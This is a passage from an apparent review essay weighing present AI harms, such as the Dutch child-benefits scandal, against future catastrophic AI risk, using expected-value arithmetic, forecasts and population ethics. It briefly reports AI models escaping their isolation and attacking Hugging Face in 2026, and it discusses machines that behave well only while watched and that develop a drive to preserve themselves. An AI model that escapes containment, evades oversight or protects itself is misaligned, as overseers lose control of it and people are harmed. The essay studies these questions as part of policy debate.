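An argument from justice relies on two claims, that present AI harms fall mostly on people who were already badly off, and that someone wronged them. The victims need not be identifiable. The evidence for the first claim is fairly good in the benefits cases. Robodebt's victims had all been on benefits, and according to the AI Incident Database, a disproportionate number of the Dutch parents labelled as fraudsters had an immigrant background. Such people may also find it hard to challenge their treatment. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* notes that the full scale of the Dutch scandal emerged only after years of investigation, and that victims without adequate support may never bring a discrimination claim.

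The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the name "priority view" to the idea that a benefit matters more the worse off the person who receives it. A small calculation shows how this works. Say that the moral value of a person's well-being is its square root. If a poor woman rises from 4 to 9, the value rises from 2 to 3, a gain of 1. If a comfortable man rises from 100 to 105, the value rises from 10 to about 10.25. Both gained five units of well-being, but hers counts about four times as much as his. (The square root is only an example, and another formula would give her more or less priority.)

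In the example, helping five comfortable men would still be slightly better than helping the one poor woman. The priority view gives the worst off extra weight, but benefits to enough other people can outweigh helping them. The view also applies to catastrophes, which would kill the poor along with everyone else. And a strict follower of Parfit might not prioritize AI at all, since a child about to die of malaria is worse off than most victims of biased software and cheaper to help.

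The claim about wrongdoing is harder to answer. The Dutch parents' own government harmed them, so it owes them compensation in a way that it would not if a storm had destroyed their homes. Having spent the money on alignment research would not excuse it, however useful the research was. Loi and colleagues argue more broadly that benefits elsewhere cannot simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

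Defenders of the future-first view can accept all of this. As with the biased lender, the duty falls on whoever did the harm, not on a private foundation. A rule against violating rights limits what a tax office may do, but it doesn't settle which future violations a foundation should prevent first. Future risks can also have identifiable culprits. Jacob Coxon accused OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which amounts to accusing them of imposing a risk on people who had not agreed to it. If he is right about the risk, those companies are already wronging everyone, including the worst off, though a wrong that has ruined someone's life is surely worse than one that has only endangered it.

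### Tractability

Andrew Ng's remark about Mars was based on the practical idea that effort should go where it can achieve something. Advocates of putting present harms first add that we can see whether a remedy for those harms works. Someone who reduces bias in a hiring program can count who gets hired afterwards, but someone who thinks she has made superintelligence safe will find out only when it exists, and by then it may be too late to try something else.

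Some remedies for present harms have clearly worked. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of abandoned systems, describes SyRI, another Dutch program for detecting welfare fraud. Local civil rights organisations sued the state, and a court halted the program because it violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Another lawsuit forced the disclosure of a different benefits algorithm, which turned out to be unconstitutional and "arbitrary". The study also covers a tool that the American company Epic introduced in 2017 to warn doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. From 2021, outside researchers found that the tool was less accurate than reported and raised many false alarms. They could show this because hospitals record which patients develop sepsis.

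But seeing a problem does not mean being able to solve it. After the Dutch benefits scandal, the obstacles were laws, budgets and paperwork. The Dutch data protection authority wrote in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the inquiry into the scandal and that other Dutch agencies were still using "ill-considered algorithms", according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). Compensation has been slow too. The minister admitted in a letter of July 2026 that the committee assessing parents' additional losses would have needed another ten to twenty years to get through its cases. The government is therefore moving the parents to quicker procedures and aims to finish by the end of 2027, two decades or more after some of them first lost their benefits.

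The other half of the argument has weakened, because researchers can now use real systems to test some work on future risks. In 2015, someone who wanted to stop a machine from escaping human control had no machine capable of it to study. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped their isolation and attacked Hugging Face. An engineer can now change the isolation, run the same tests again and count the escapes, much as an auditor counts a sepsis tool's false alarms.

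Defenders of the present-first view can reply that this covers only part of the problem, because the count includes only the escapes that someone notices. The dangerous machine in the paperclip story behaves well while humans are strong enough to interfere, so it would pass the test. A safety method that works on today's models might therefore fail on the ones that matter most. I think this is the strongest remaining part of the argument from tractability. It is a reason to expect less from each safety experiment, but it no longer supports Ng's claim that nobody can do productive work.

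### Power

Some supporters of the present-first view think the main question is who decides what counts as the great danger of AI, because those people also influence where money goes and which laws parliaments pass. They currently belong mostly to wealthy companies, foundations and universities in a few countries, and are likely to overlook harms that they do not suffer or that they profit from. These supporters conclude that we should give priority to the harms that less powerful people report.

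Arthur Gwagwa and Warmhold Mollema of Utrecht University apply part of this reasoning to poorer countries in *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024). They argue that what people consider the "worst case" varies by culture, because it depends on what they mean by intelligence. Their "more realistic" worst case is a world in which rich countries and companies write the rules for AI and everyone else has to live with them. They borrow the term "hermeneutical injustice" from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. People suffer this injustice when their exclusion leaves society without a shared way of understanding an important part of their experience. For example, if a chatbot treats a woman according to foreign ideas about gender, she may have trouble getting regulators to see this as a harm.

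Kaspersen and Wallach are more suspicious. They ask the reader to imagine a billionaire whose technology does damage now and might wipe out humanity later. He fears regulation of the present damage, so he pays to promote thinkers who worry about the distant danger. Loi and colleagues argue that existential risk suits AI companies because it does not threaten their profits. If the machines stay under control, the business continues, and if humanity dies out, profits no longer matter. They also mention a fellowship, funded by Open Philanthropy, that placed someone in Senator Martin Heinrich's office in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy.

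The fellowship is evidence of access, but it does not show that Heinrich decided anything differently. The claim about profits is too simple, because some proposals for preventing catastrophe would cost AI companies a great deal. The 2023 letter, for example, asked them to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Powerful people also disagree about the risk, since two of President Trump's AI advisers dismissed the fear of catastrophe.

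A suspicious motive does not make a claim false. A fire alarm company profits when people fear fires, but fires are still a real danger. Gwagwa and Mollema are right that people in Nairobi and San Francisco may imagine different worst cases, but a catastrophe that killed everybody would reach both cities. The argument from power does support changing who sets priorities. If Kenyan workers, Dutch parents and disabled people had a real say, they might choose present harms. They might also worry about extinction, and supporters of the argument would then have to listen to them.

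### AlgorithmWatch's moderate version

AlgorithmWatch uses versions of the arguments from certainty, justice and power but draws a milder conclusion. In its September 2025 position paper, it takes "current, short-term, mid-term, as well as long-term risks" from AI seriously and rejects AGI only as the "sole focus" of the debate. It also accepts that people in the future matter morally.

Loi and colleagues object to three habits of thought. The first is treating AGI as inevitable, so that citizens discuss how to live with it and forget to ask whether they want it. The second is false precision, the use of made-up probabilities as if they were measurements. The third is an "illusion of neutrality". A focus on extinction looks impartial because nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, but it leaves out harms to dignity and justice because they are hard to quantify. Loi and colleagues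 argue that no present harm can ever compete as long as people multiply even a 1 per cent chance of extinction by a practically endless number of future lives.

That criticism is valid, but only against one kind of future-first view. Coxon and Hubinger were talking about people now alive dying within about ten years, which is alarming even without considering endless future generations. The complaint about inevitability doesn't apply to everyone either, because people who call for a pause in AI development treat AGI as something humans can choose not to build.

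Loi and colleagues also say that long-term concerns receive "outsized resources", and cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety research, a figure from a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong. They give no matching figure for work on present harms, so a reader cannot tell whether $336 million is outsized.

AlgorithmWatch wants governments to protect rights, involve the people affected and hold companies accountable, rather than focus on AGI. Its own work includes methods for assessing how an AI system affects fundamental rights, tests of chatbots' safeguards against misinformation in German and Swiss elections, and investigations of data centres and of the conditions of workers who train AI. None of its examples is about keeping a powerful system under human control. Near the end of the paper, AlgorithmWatch also writes that what is at stake "is not whether humanity survives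 an abstract future intelligence". This is hard to reconcile with the promise to take long-term risks seriously, and AlgorithmWatch does not say how much it would spend on preventing another escape like the one in July 2026.

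## The case for putting future catastrophe first

Supporters of the future-first view have two main arguments. One is based only on the 8 billion people now alive, and the other, which Loi and colleagues criticised, also includes future generations. The two are easy to confuse because both involve a small probability of an enormous loss, but several well-known objections apply mainly or only to the second.

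Derek Parfit compared a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. If only people now alive count, the two wars are almost equally bad, because the first kills 7.92 billion people and the second kills 80 million more. Parfit thought the second was far worse, since it would also prevent everything humanity might have gone on to do.

### Counting only people alive now

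Say a research programme would lower the probability of human extinction by 1 in 10,000. In 9,999 cases out of 10,000 it makes no difference, and in the remaining case it saves everybody. Its expected value in lives is

8,000,000,000 × 1/10,000 = 800,000.

Whether that is a good use of money depends on the alternatives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use insecticide-treated bednets as their benchmark for help in the near future, at about $4,000 for each life saved from malaria. At that price, saving 800,000 lives costs $3.2 billion, so the research programme is the better buy if it costs less. (The comparison slightly flatters the programme, because nets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person.)

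Comparing this with present AI harms requires one more judgment, because most of those harms are not deaths. Suppose that ruining the lives of ten Dutch parents is as bad as killing one person. Then the benefits scandal, with its 43,753 recognised victims, was as bad as about 4,400 deaths, and it would take roughly 180 such scandals to equal 800,000. Readers can choose a different ratio, but only a very different one would reverse the order. But an audit that prevents a scandal may cost a few million euros, while the research programme may cost billions.

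The argument doesn't require an unusual moral theory, since someone who cares only about people alive today, and about each of them equally, can accept all of it. But it depends on the figure of 1 in 10,000, and nobody has measured how much a given piece of research lowers the probability of extinction.

### What the experts estimate

The smaller the risk of extinction, the harder it is for the programme to reduce it by the required amount. The programme has to remove a thousandth of the risk if the probability of extinction is 10 per cent, but about one thirty-eighth if it is 0.38 per cent, which is much harder.

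The figure of 0.38 per cent comes from a study of superforecasters and other experts. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) contrasts it with a much gloomier estimate by nine forecasters. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) reports results from the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. "P(doom)" is common shorthand for someone's estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe. *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* (Hanania) cites a December 2024 survey of researchers.

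| Who made the estimate | Event | By when | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | AI kills all humans | Within ten years | Over 10% |
| Researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | No date given | 10% (median); middle half from 1% to 25% |
| 89 superforecasters and other experts | AI causes extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |
| The same group | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity | 2100 | 2.1% |
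| Nine forecasters, 2023 | AI kills most of humanity | 2200 | 30.5% |
| Automatic AI Risks Outlook | AI kills about a billion people | 2030 | Under 0.5% |
| The same project | AI kills about a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |

The table's rows describe different events and dates, but that hardly explains the eighty-fold gap between 0.38 and 30.5 per cent. Experts' answers in a 2022 survey that Hanania also mentions ranged from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Geoffrey Hinton conceded in his BBC interview that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

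The timing of a catastrophe matters a great deal if only people now alive count. Most of them will have died of other causes by 2100, and a catastrophe in 2200 would kill none of them. So this argument depends on there being a substantial risk within the next few decades, which recent forecasts of early AGI make more plausible.

### Big bang, low bar

In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) proposes that the worse a possible failure would be, the less probable it must be before we can safely ignore it. He wanted a slogan for this principle that people would remember as easily as "correlation is not causation".

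A simple calculation shows why the principle makes sense. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster, *L* the loss it would cause, and *C* the cost of a precaution that would prevent it. The precaution is worthwhile if *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, so we may ignore the danger only if *p* is below *C*/*L*. Suppose the precaution costs $1 billion, which would save 250,000 lives if spent on bednets. If the disaster would kill 8 million people, the precaution is worthwhile at any probability above 1 in 32. If it would kill 8 billion, the threshold falls to 1 in 32,000.

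Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing the crew of seven. Cold weather had caused the seals in its booster rockets to fail. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals, had argued for hours that it was too cold to launch, but their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure. When the physicist Richard Feynman asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about 1 in 100.

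Price wants a much stricter standard for a danger to the whole species, and he looks to commercial aviation for one. There are about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident per 10 million flights. He treats this rate as a very crude upper limit on the risk people should accept from AI. Hubinger's 10 per cent is a million times higher, and even 0.38 per cent is 38,000 times higher. The comparison is crude because the aviation figure covers one flight, while the AI figures cover a decade or more. But a crash kills a few hundred people at most, so the limit for AI should arguably be lower still.

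Price concludes that the two sides do not bear an equal burden of proof. A criminal court demands more from the prosecution than from the defence because convicting an innocent person is so bad. An emergency department accepts many false alarms to avoid sending home a patient who is having a heart attack. With AI, the worst mistake would be to dismiss a real danger, so anyone who wants to set the danger aside must show that it is extremely improbable, while anyone who wants others to take it seriously needs to show much less. Price directed this argument at *Nature*, whose 2023 editorial had called for an end to talk of AI doomsday.

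*In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence*, a September 2026 commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, places the burden of proof on those who raise the alarm. It warns that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to avoid it seems tolerable, although the severity of an outcome tells us little about its probability. It takes as its model the work of physicists on what became the atomic bomb project, who asked in 1942 whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated that the air would lose energy faster than the reactions released it, and the first test went ahead in 1945.

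These two rules conflict less than they seem to. Believing that AI will probably kill everyone requires strong evidence, but spending money to find out whether it could requires much less. In the formula, *C* is small for a research project and large for a law that halts an industry, so the research needs less evidence to justify it. Price's principle makes a strong case for investigating the danger and a weaker one for putting it ahead of everything else. Price himself wants one inclusive community to deal with both kinds of risk, and does not ask for catastrophic risk to take priority.

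### Adding future generations

The argument from future generations starts with the number of people who might live after us. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, quotes a calculation that Nick Bostrom published in 2013. Bostrom assumed that a billion people would live on Earth at any one time for another billion years. If each lives for a hundred years, that makes 10¹⁶ future lives (a 1 followed by sixteen zeros). Lowering the probability of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸, then saves

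10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸

lives in expectation, or a hundred million. Bostrom considered this conservative, because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

Greaves and MacAskill make a more careful case for strong longtermism. By "the far future" they mean everything after roughly the next hundred years. Their claim concerns the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society should spend money that could go to any cause. They argue that in those decisions, every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near future. They think we can do many times more good in the far future, though they don't consider the good we can do in the near future small.

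In their lowest scenario, humanity stays on Earth for another million years with 10 billion lives per century, which makes 10¹⁴ lives. If people settle the solar system, there would be 10²⁷ lives, and if they settle the Milky Way, 10³⁶. None of this may happen, but an expected value is an average, so a few enormous possibilities can dominate it. A 50 per cent chance that humanity has no future halves the expected number of lives, whereas a 1 per cent chance of 10¹⁸ lives instead of 10¹⁴ multiplies it by about a hundred.

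Counting future lives makes it far easier for work on preventing extinction to do as much good as other ways of saving lives. A million dollars' worth of bednets saves 250 people. If only people now alive count, a million dollars spent on preventing extinction has to lower its probability by 1 in 32 million to do as well. If 10¹⁴ future lives count, a reduction of 1 in 400 billion is enough.

The argument also needs the moral premise that a person's welfare matters equally whenever she lives, as Greaves and MacAskill admit in the 2019 version of their paper. If welfare lost 1 per cent of its importance with every year of delay, a life today would count about 23,000 times as much as one a thousand years from now. Few philosophers defend such a discount, since it is hard to explain why a child's pain should matter less because she is born later.

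### Neglect

Supporters of the future-first view also often argue that one more person working to prevent catastrophe can achieve a lot because so few people do. The first researchers in a field can choose the most useful projects, leaving the rest to those who come later. Greaves and MacAskill think that, except when dealing with climate change and nuclear waste, people essentially never consider how their actions will affect civilisation hundreds of years from now.

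*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports another sign of neglect. Of the 111 AI experts surveyed, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea behind the paperclip story that machines with very different goals would all have reason to preserve themselves.

It is harder to judge whether preventing future catastrophe gets too much money. The $336 million that AlgorithmWatch called outsized would have saved about 84,000 people if spent on bednets. It did as much good for people now alive if it lowered the probability of extinction by 1 in 95,000. But we can't tell from one funder's 2023 total which cause is more neglected today. Catastrophic risk from AI no longer lacks public attention, and Harford suspects that people absorbed by AI have stopped worrying enough about nuclear war and pandemics.

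People may also neglect a problem for the good reason that they do not know how to solve it. And if the argument persuades people to act, the problem will not stay neglected. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, point out that the standard arguments establish only a minimal longtermism, which concerns the value of a little more spending in a few kinds of decision. They leave open whether the far future would still come first after society had spent much more on it.

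### Invented probabilities

Critics raise at least five objections to the future-first view. Doubts about the probability of catastrophe affect both arguments, because both multiply the harm by that probability. Objections about tiny probabilities and unforeseeable effects mainly affect the argument from future generations. Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic, and the view that merely possible people have no claim on us, affect only that argument.

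The fullest version of the complaint about invented numbers, which AlgorithmWatch also makes, is *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that its authors republished in autumn 2026. Besides the missing reference class, the essay considers whether a theory could supply the probability. We can work out that a die has a one in six chance of landing on six without rolling it, and scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact by combining records with physics. There is no such theory for AI extinction, which leaves only personal judgment. The essay concludes that governments should not limit people's freedom on the basis of such judgments, because reasonable people can reject them. It does not object to companies and other private decision-makers using the forecasts if they find them helpful, so a foundation may still act on them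 even if the essay is right.

Price replies that catastrophic AI risks differ from ordinary risks only in degree. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials either, and decision-makers must often work with rough and disputed estimates. Choosing to do nothing also rests on a guess about the probability. The Automatic AI Risks Outlook suggests a partial remedy, since it also forecasts smaller AI disasters, such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. Observers can check those forecasts, and forecasters who do badly on small disasters deserve less trust on large ones.

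Field's survey helps explain why the experts disagree so much. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Some saw AI as a controllable tool that has no goals of its own and that people can always switch off. Others saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. A person's P(doom) may therefore mostly reflect a prior belief about what AI is, and averaging the numbers will not show which belief is correct.

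The two camps agreed on more than this suggests. Of all the experts, 77 per cent thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 per cent thought people generally overstate those risks, so at least a fifth thought both. The least worried experts also knew the least about safety research, although this may be because worried people read more about it. The percentages are only a rough guide, because nine in ten of the people Field contacted did not reply, and most of the safety researchers who did reply came from one fellowship programme.

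A November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal expressed scepticism about P(doom) and also argued that extinction is the wrong standard. It criticised a 2025 study by the research organisation RAND, which had ruled out extinction by nuclear war because the world has too few usable warheads. Such a war could still kill hundreds of millions of people, perhaps billions. Anyone who counts only people now alive can accept this point and include those deaths in the expected toll of future catastrophes. By that count, a catastrophe that kills 800 million people is a tenth as bad as extinction, and it may be more than ten times as likely. The sharp distinction between killing nearly everyone and killing everyone matters only to people who also count future generations.

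### Tiny chances of huge stakes

Bostrom himself described a problem for anyone who multiplies small probabilities by huge stakes. In his story, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring him a much larger reward the next day. Pascal thinks the man is almost certainly lying, so the mugger raises the promised reward until, even multiplied by Pascal's tiny probability, it is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal always maximises expected value, he has to hand the wallet over, and he would have to do the same for any liar who promised enough.

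Price answers that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This is a good answer if only people now alive count. Nobody needs an unusual decision theory to worry about a 10 per cent chance of death, or even 0.38 per cent. A single donor may change that chance by only one in many millions, but a single voter also has a tiny effect on an election, and few people think voting is like paying the mugger in Pascal's mugging.

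The answer works less well for future generations. In Greaves and MacAskill's calculation, even a 0.01 per cent chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² expected lives, so nearly all the value comes from one improbable scenario. They acknowledge that their treatment of very small probabilities is controversial and may be essential to their case. One way to resist the mugger is to ignore every probability below some threshold, but a person could then divide a large danger into a million small ones and ignore them all.

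### Cluelessness

Every action has consequences that nobody can foresee. Thorstad imagines a driver who might run over the future founder of a world government, or her chief opponent, and adds that the government might have been bad anyway. If the unforeseeable effects of an action over millions of years are much larger than the foreseeable ones, we may have no idea whether the action does more good than harm. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness, and it is most serious for arguments about the far future.

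MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021) reply in *The moral case for long-term thinking* that people can influence some parts of the far future predictably enough, citing extinction risk and AI. Extinction is permanent, whereas the effects of most events, such as missing a train, usually fade.

The argument from people now alive also depends on predicting effects that are hard to foresee, though over a shorter period. A technique that makes AI easier to control may also make it easier to sell, and the profits could pay for more dangerous models. Funders have to guess whether the technique will reduce risk more than those models increase it. But they will have some evidence about sales and accidents within a few years, while they will never be able to observe effects in the year 10,000.

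### Thorstad's corrections to the arithmetic

Thorstad accepts, for the sake of argument, that future lives count fully and that we should maximise expected value, but he still thinks longtermists overestimate the value of preventing extinction.

One mistake concerns time. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of a percentage point sounds small, but people can live all of his 10¹⁶ lives only if humanity survives 10 million centuries in a row. If the risk of extinction in each century is *r*, the probability of surviving them all is

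(1 − *r*)¹⁰’⁰⁰⁰’⁰⁰⁰.

For this to reach even 10⁻⁸, the risk per century, *r*, has to be below about 2 in a million. Many longtermists put the risk for this century at 15 to 20 per cent. The seemingly tiny reduction therefore requires making every century about 100,000 times safer than these longtermists think this one is. Nobody alive today can do that for people a million years from now.

Another mistake is to estimate the benefit of protecting humanity from one danger without accounting for the others it will face. If the risk stays at *r* in every century, humanity will survive for (1 − *r*)/*r* more centuries on average, which is only four if the risk is 20 per cent. In Thorstad's model, lowering this century's risk by an amount *f* saves *v* × *f*/*r* lives, where *v* is the number of lives per century. The table applies this formula to the research programme that lowers the risk by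 1 in 10,000, with 10 billion lives per century.

| Whose lives count, and the risk they face | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|
| Only people now alive | 800,000 |
| Future generations, 20% risk in every century | 5 million |
| Future generations, 1% risk in every century | 100 million |
| Future generations, 0.1% risk in every century | 1 billion |
| 10¹⁴ future lives, no other risk | 10 billion |

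With a risk of 20 per cent, counting future generations makes the programme only about six times as valuable as it was without them. The more dangerous the world is, the less surviving this century is worth to longtermists, because something else will probably kill our descendants soon afterwards. Longtermists who stress how high the risk is may therefore be weakening their own case. They avoid this problem if, as the philosopher Toby Ord thinks, humanity is going through a "time of perils" and the risk will soon fall and stay low. People who want to prevent catastrophe only for the sake of those now alive do not need this hypothesis.

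Longtermists also tend to confuse how many people could live with how many will. Women worldwide now have about 2.3 children on average, and the number is falling. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears that if the average settles at 1.66, at most 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born. If conscious digital minds are possible, they might far exceed that number.

Such corrections can change what a donor should do. In the most favourable version of a well-known estimate, a $250 billion programme against biological catastrophes would save a year of life for between 13 cents and $5. If the background risk is 20 per cent and the programme protects only this century, Thorstad calculates a cost of $250 to $1,000. The best global health charities save a year of life for about $100.

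Longtermists can reply that nobody knows the risk will stay high. Even a 1 per cent chance that it soon falls to almost nothing, as in the last row of the table, adds 100 million expected lives. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a response to the paper, mentions an estimate of 10⁵² possible future lives, which would dwarf any of these corrections. The arithmetic is sound, but the case again depends on a small chance of an enormous future, and a person who would not pay the mugger may not accept it.

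### People who may never exist

Many people doubt that it is good to create happy people. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality asks us to make people happy but is neutral about making happy people. On a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody, and nobody is worse off for never having existed. A couple who decide against having children do not wrong the children they would have had. On this view, extinction would be terrible for the 8 billion people it killed, and for any children born before it happened, but the absence of later generations would not be bad for anyone.

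Views of this kind have awkward consequences. Nearly everyone would think a couple had a reason not to have a child if they knew that any child of theirs would live in constant agony and die at three. But if a possible child's misery counts against creating her, it is hard to explain why her happiness would not count in favour of it.

Parfit also observed that large policies affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two, entirely different people exist than would have otherwise. If careless AI policy leaves the people of 2200 under a permanent dictatorship, they cannot say that it made them worse off, because under a better policy they would never have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, the policy was therefore not wrong on their account, although most of us would say it was.

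Greaves and MacAskill say that their case holds under several views of population ethics. Some existential catastrophes would not cause extinction, which helps their case. If people will exist in 2200 in any case, we can try to make their lives better without deciding whether it is good to add more people. Johann Frick argues instead that humanity's survival may be valuable in itself, even if we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy.

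Someone who rejects all of this can still put future catastrophe first while counting 800,000 lives instead of billions. But they then have to care much more about what the work costs and whether the danger will arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today.

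## Whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms

A person can support work on preventing AI catastrophe and still think people talk about catastrophe too much. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, holds roughly this view. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, quotes him as saying that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse", but that 1,000 other things also worry him and are already going to happen. One is AI's effect on jobs. Mollick wants policies that encourage employers to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them, and he fears nobody will be able to discuss such policies if all the panic is about AI killing everyone.

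The distraction argument says that talk of existential risk draws attention and resources away from present harms. Noema's 2023 essay *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* suggests this could happen because people and institutions can attend to only a few things at once and take cues from one another about what deserves attention, so a whole society can end up focused on the same issue. The essay mentions regulators, the public and AI researchers as groups that talk of a rogue superintelligence might distract. Testing the argument requires different evidence for each group, since a survey can show what the public worries about but not what a regulator's staff did last year.

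Critics also disagree about what is losing attention. In September 2026, Andrew Ng called the fear of extinction "much more science fiction than science". According to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*, he thought it could distract people from practical safety work, such as better testing and safeguards. Fakti.bg's *AI Should Not Be Reduced to a National Security Issue* reports that Timnit Gebru told CNN the conversation keeps shifting to future autonomous machines and rivalry between countries, leaving discrimination, opaque decisions and the power of a few companies in the background. If attention shifted as Ng wants, much of it would go to engineers who test AI models, which might not help the victims of a biased benefits program. Gebru also blames talk of national rivalry, and people who neglect discrimination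 because they are thinking about China will go on neglecting it even if everyone stops talking about extinction.

### What companies gain

Many critics also claim that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because they profit from it. This claim about motive needs its own evidence, because talk of extinction could crowd out other subjects even if everyone involved is sincere, and a company could try to distract the public and fail.

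*Nature*'s June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, to which Huw Price replied, made two main objections to doomsday talk. Neither depends on people having limited attention. The first is that the image of an all-powerful machine makes countries compete to develop AI, which encourages investment in technology companies and weakens the case for regulating them. *Nature* added that a race to build AI weapons was already under way and could itself end in catastrophe. The second is that doomsday talk lets a small and rather uniform group of executives and technologists dominate the conversation.

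Critics have since suggested several other ways that talk of extinction benefits AI companies. In NPR's *Could AI kill us all?* (2026), Thomas Dekeyser of the University of Southampton says he thinks that such stories make AI look "ultrapowerful", which suits companies seeking enormous investment. In CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026), Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, says that they help the laboratories recruit a certain type of employee. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Emily Bender, who compares the companies' warnings to telling people to "look over here" and ignore the environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

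In Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accuses Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of marketing faulty systems as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody can hold them liable under existing laws. She calls this "regulatory capture", which means an industry gaining control over the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The investor Steve Eisman, known for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, suspects nearly the opposite. He told CNBC that AI companies have little protection from competitors and are "trying to manufacture a crisis that will create regulation".

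Both could be right if the companies want rules that would burden smaller rivals but not themselves. For example, a large company might welcome an expensive licence for powerful models and oppose a law that let injured users sue. But if someone treats support for regulation and opposition to it as equally good signs of a hidden motive, nothing a company does could refute their theory.

The companies don't all behave as the theory predicts either. Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies use, so it gains from investment in nearly all of them. If fear of AI reliably attracted investment, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would have good reason to spread it. Instead he rejects calls for a broad slowdown and describes safety as "an engineering problem, not a legal one". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta also opposes a coordinated slowdown. He says competition and the threat of lawsuits already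 give companies enough reason to be careful.

Jacob Coxon, who worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" that it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. This is some evidence that the researchers are sincere, but it does not show what the executives or their publicity departments think. Ball grants that technology leaders now seem to believe in the myth of their own dangerous genius, although he thinks they exploited it ruthlessly. People often sincerely believe things that are good for their business, and knowing whether the executives were sincere would not establish whether their warnings did harm or made anyone care less about discrimination.

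There is also reason to doubt *Nature*'s concern that doomsday talk weakens the case for regulation. *The Nation*'s "Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers" responded to the break-ins of summer 2026 and to Coxon's warning by telling readers to be afraid and "regulate aggressively". One left-wing magazine does not represent public opinion, but its conclusion is a natural one, because people who think a product might kill them seldom oppose regulating it.

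### Four claimed effects

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restate the distraction argument as a formal argument.

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, it lets companies frame public discussion around future risks, and it leads politicians to concentrate on AI that does not exist yet.
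2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

Therefore it distracts from those harms.

One of the seven researchers, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so the group has some stake in the answer. But their reasoning relies on public events that readers can check. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of existential risk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone. The table summarises their answers.

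| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did the talk cause it? | Would it distract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion | No evidence that it did | Not shown, since investment could support work on both kinds of harm |
| Executives dominate policy debates | Partly. They are prominent, but so are academics and others | Probably not. They already had power and money | It could, but companies resist regulation in many industries |
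| Companies frame discussion around future risks | Little evidence | Doubtful. Whistleblowers accused OpenAI of stopping staff from reporting risks | Somewhat, if companies also played down present harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | No. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

Their argument about investment is convincing. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022 and impressed both investors and people who worry about extinction, so investment and worry would have risen together even if neither influenced the other.

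They are less convincing about executives. They point out that leaders of the tobacco and energy industries also dominated debates about their products, usually by playing down the danger. This shows that rich companies can be heard without warning of catastrophe, but it does not explain why some AI executives play the danger up, which is what makes their critics suspicious.

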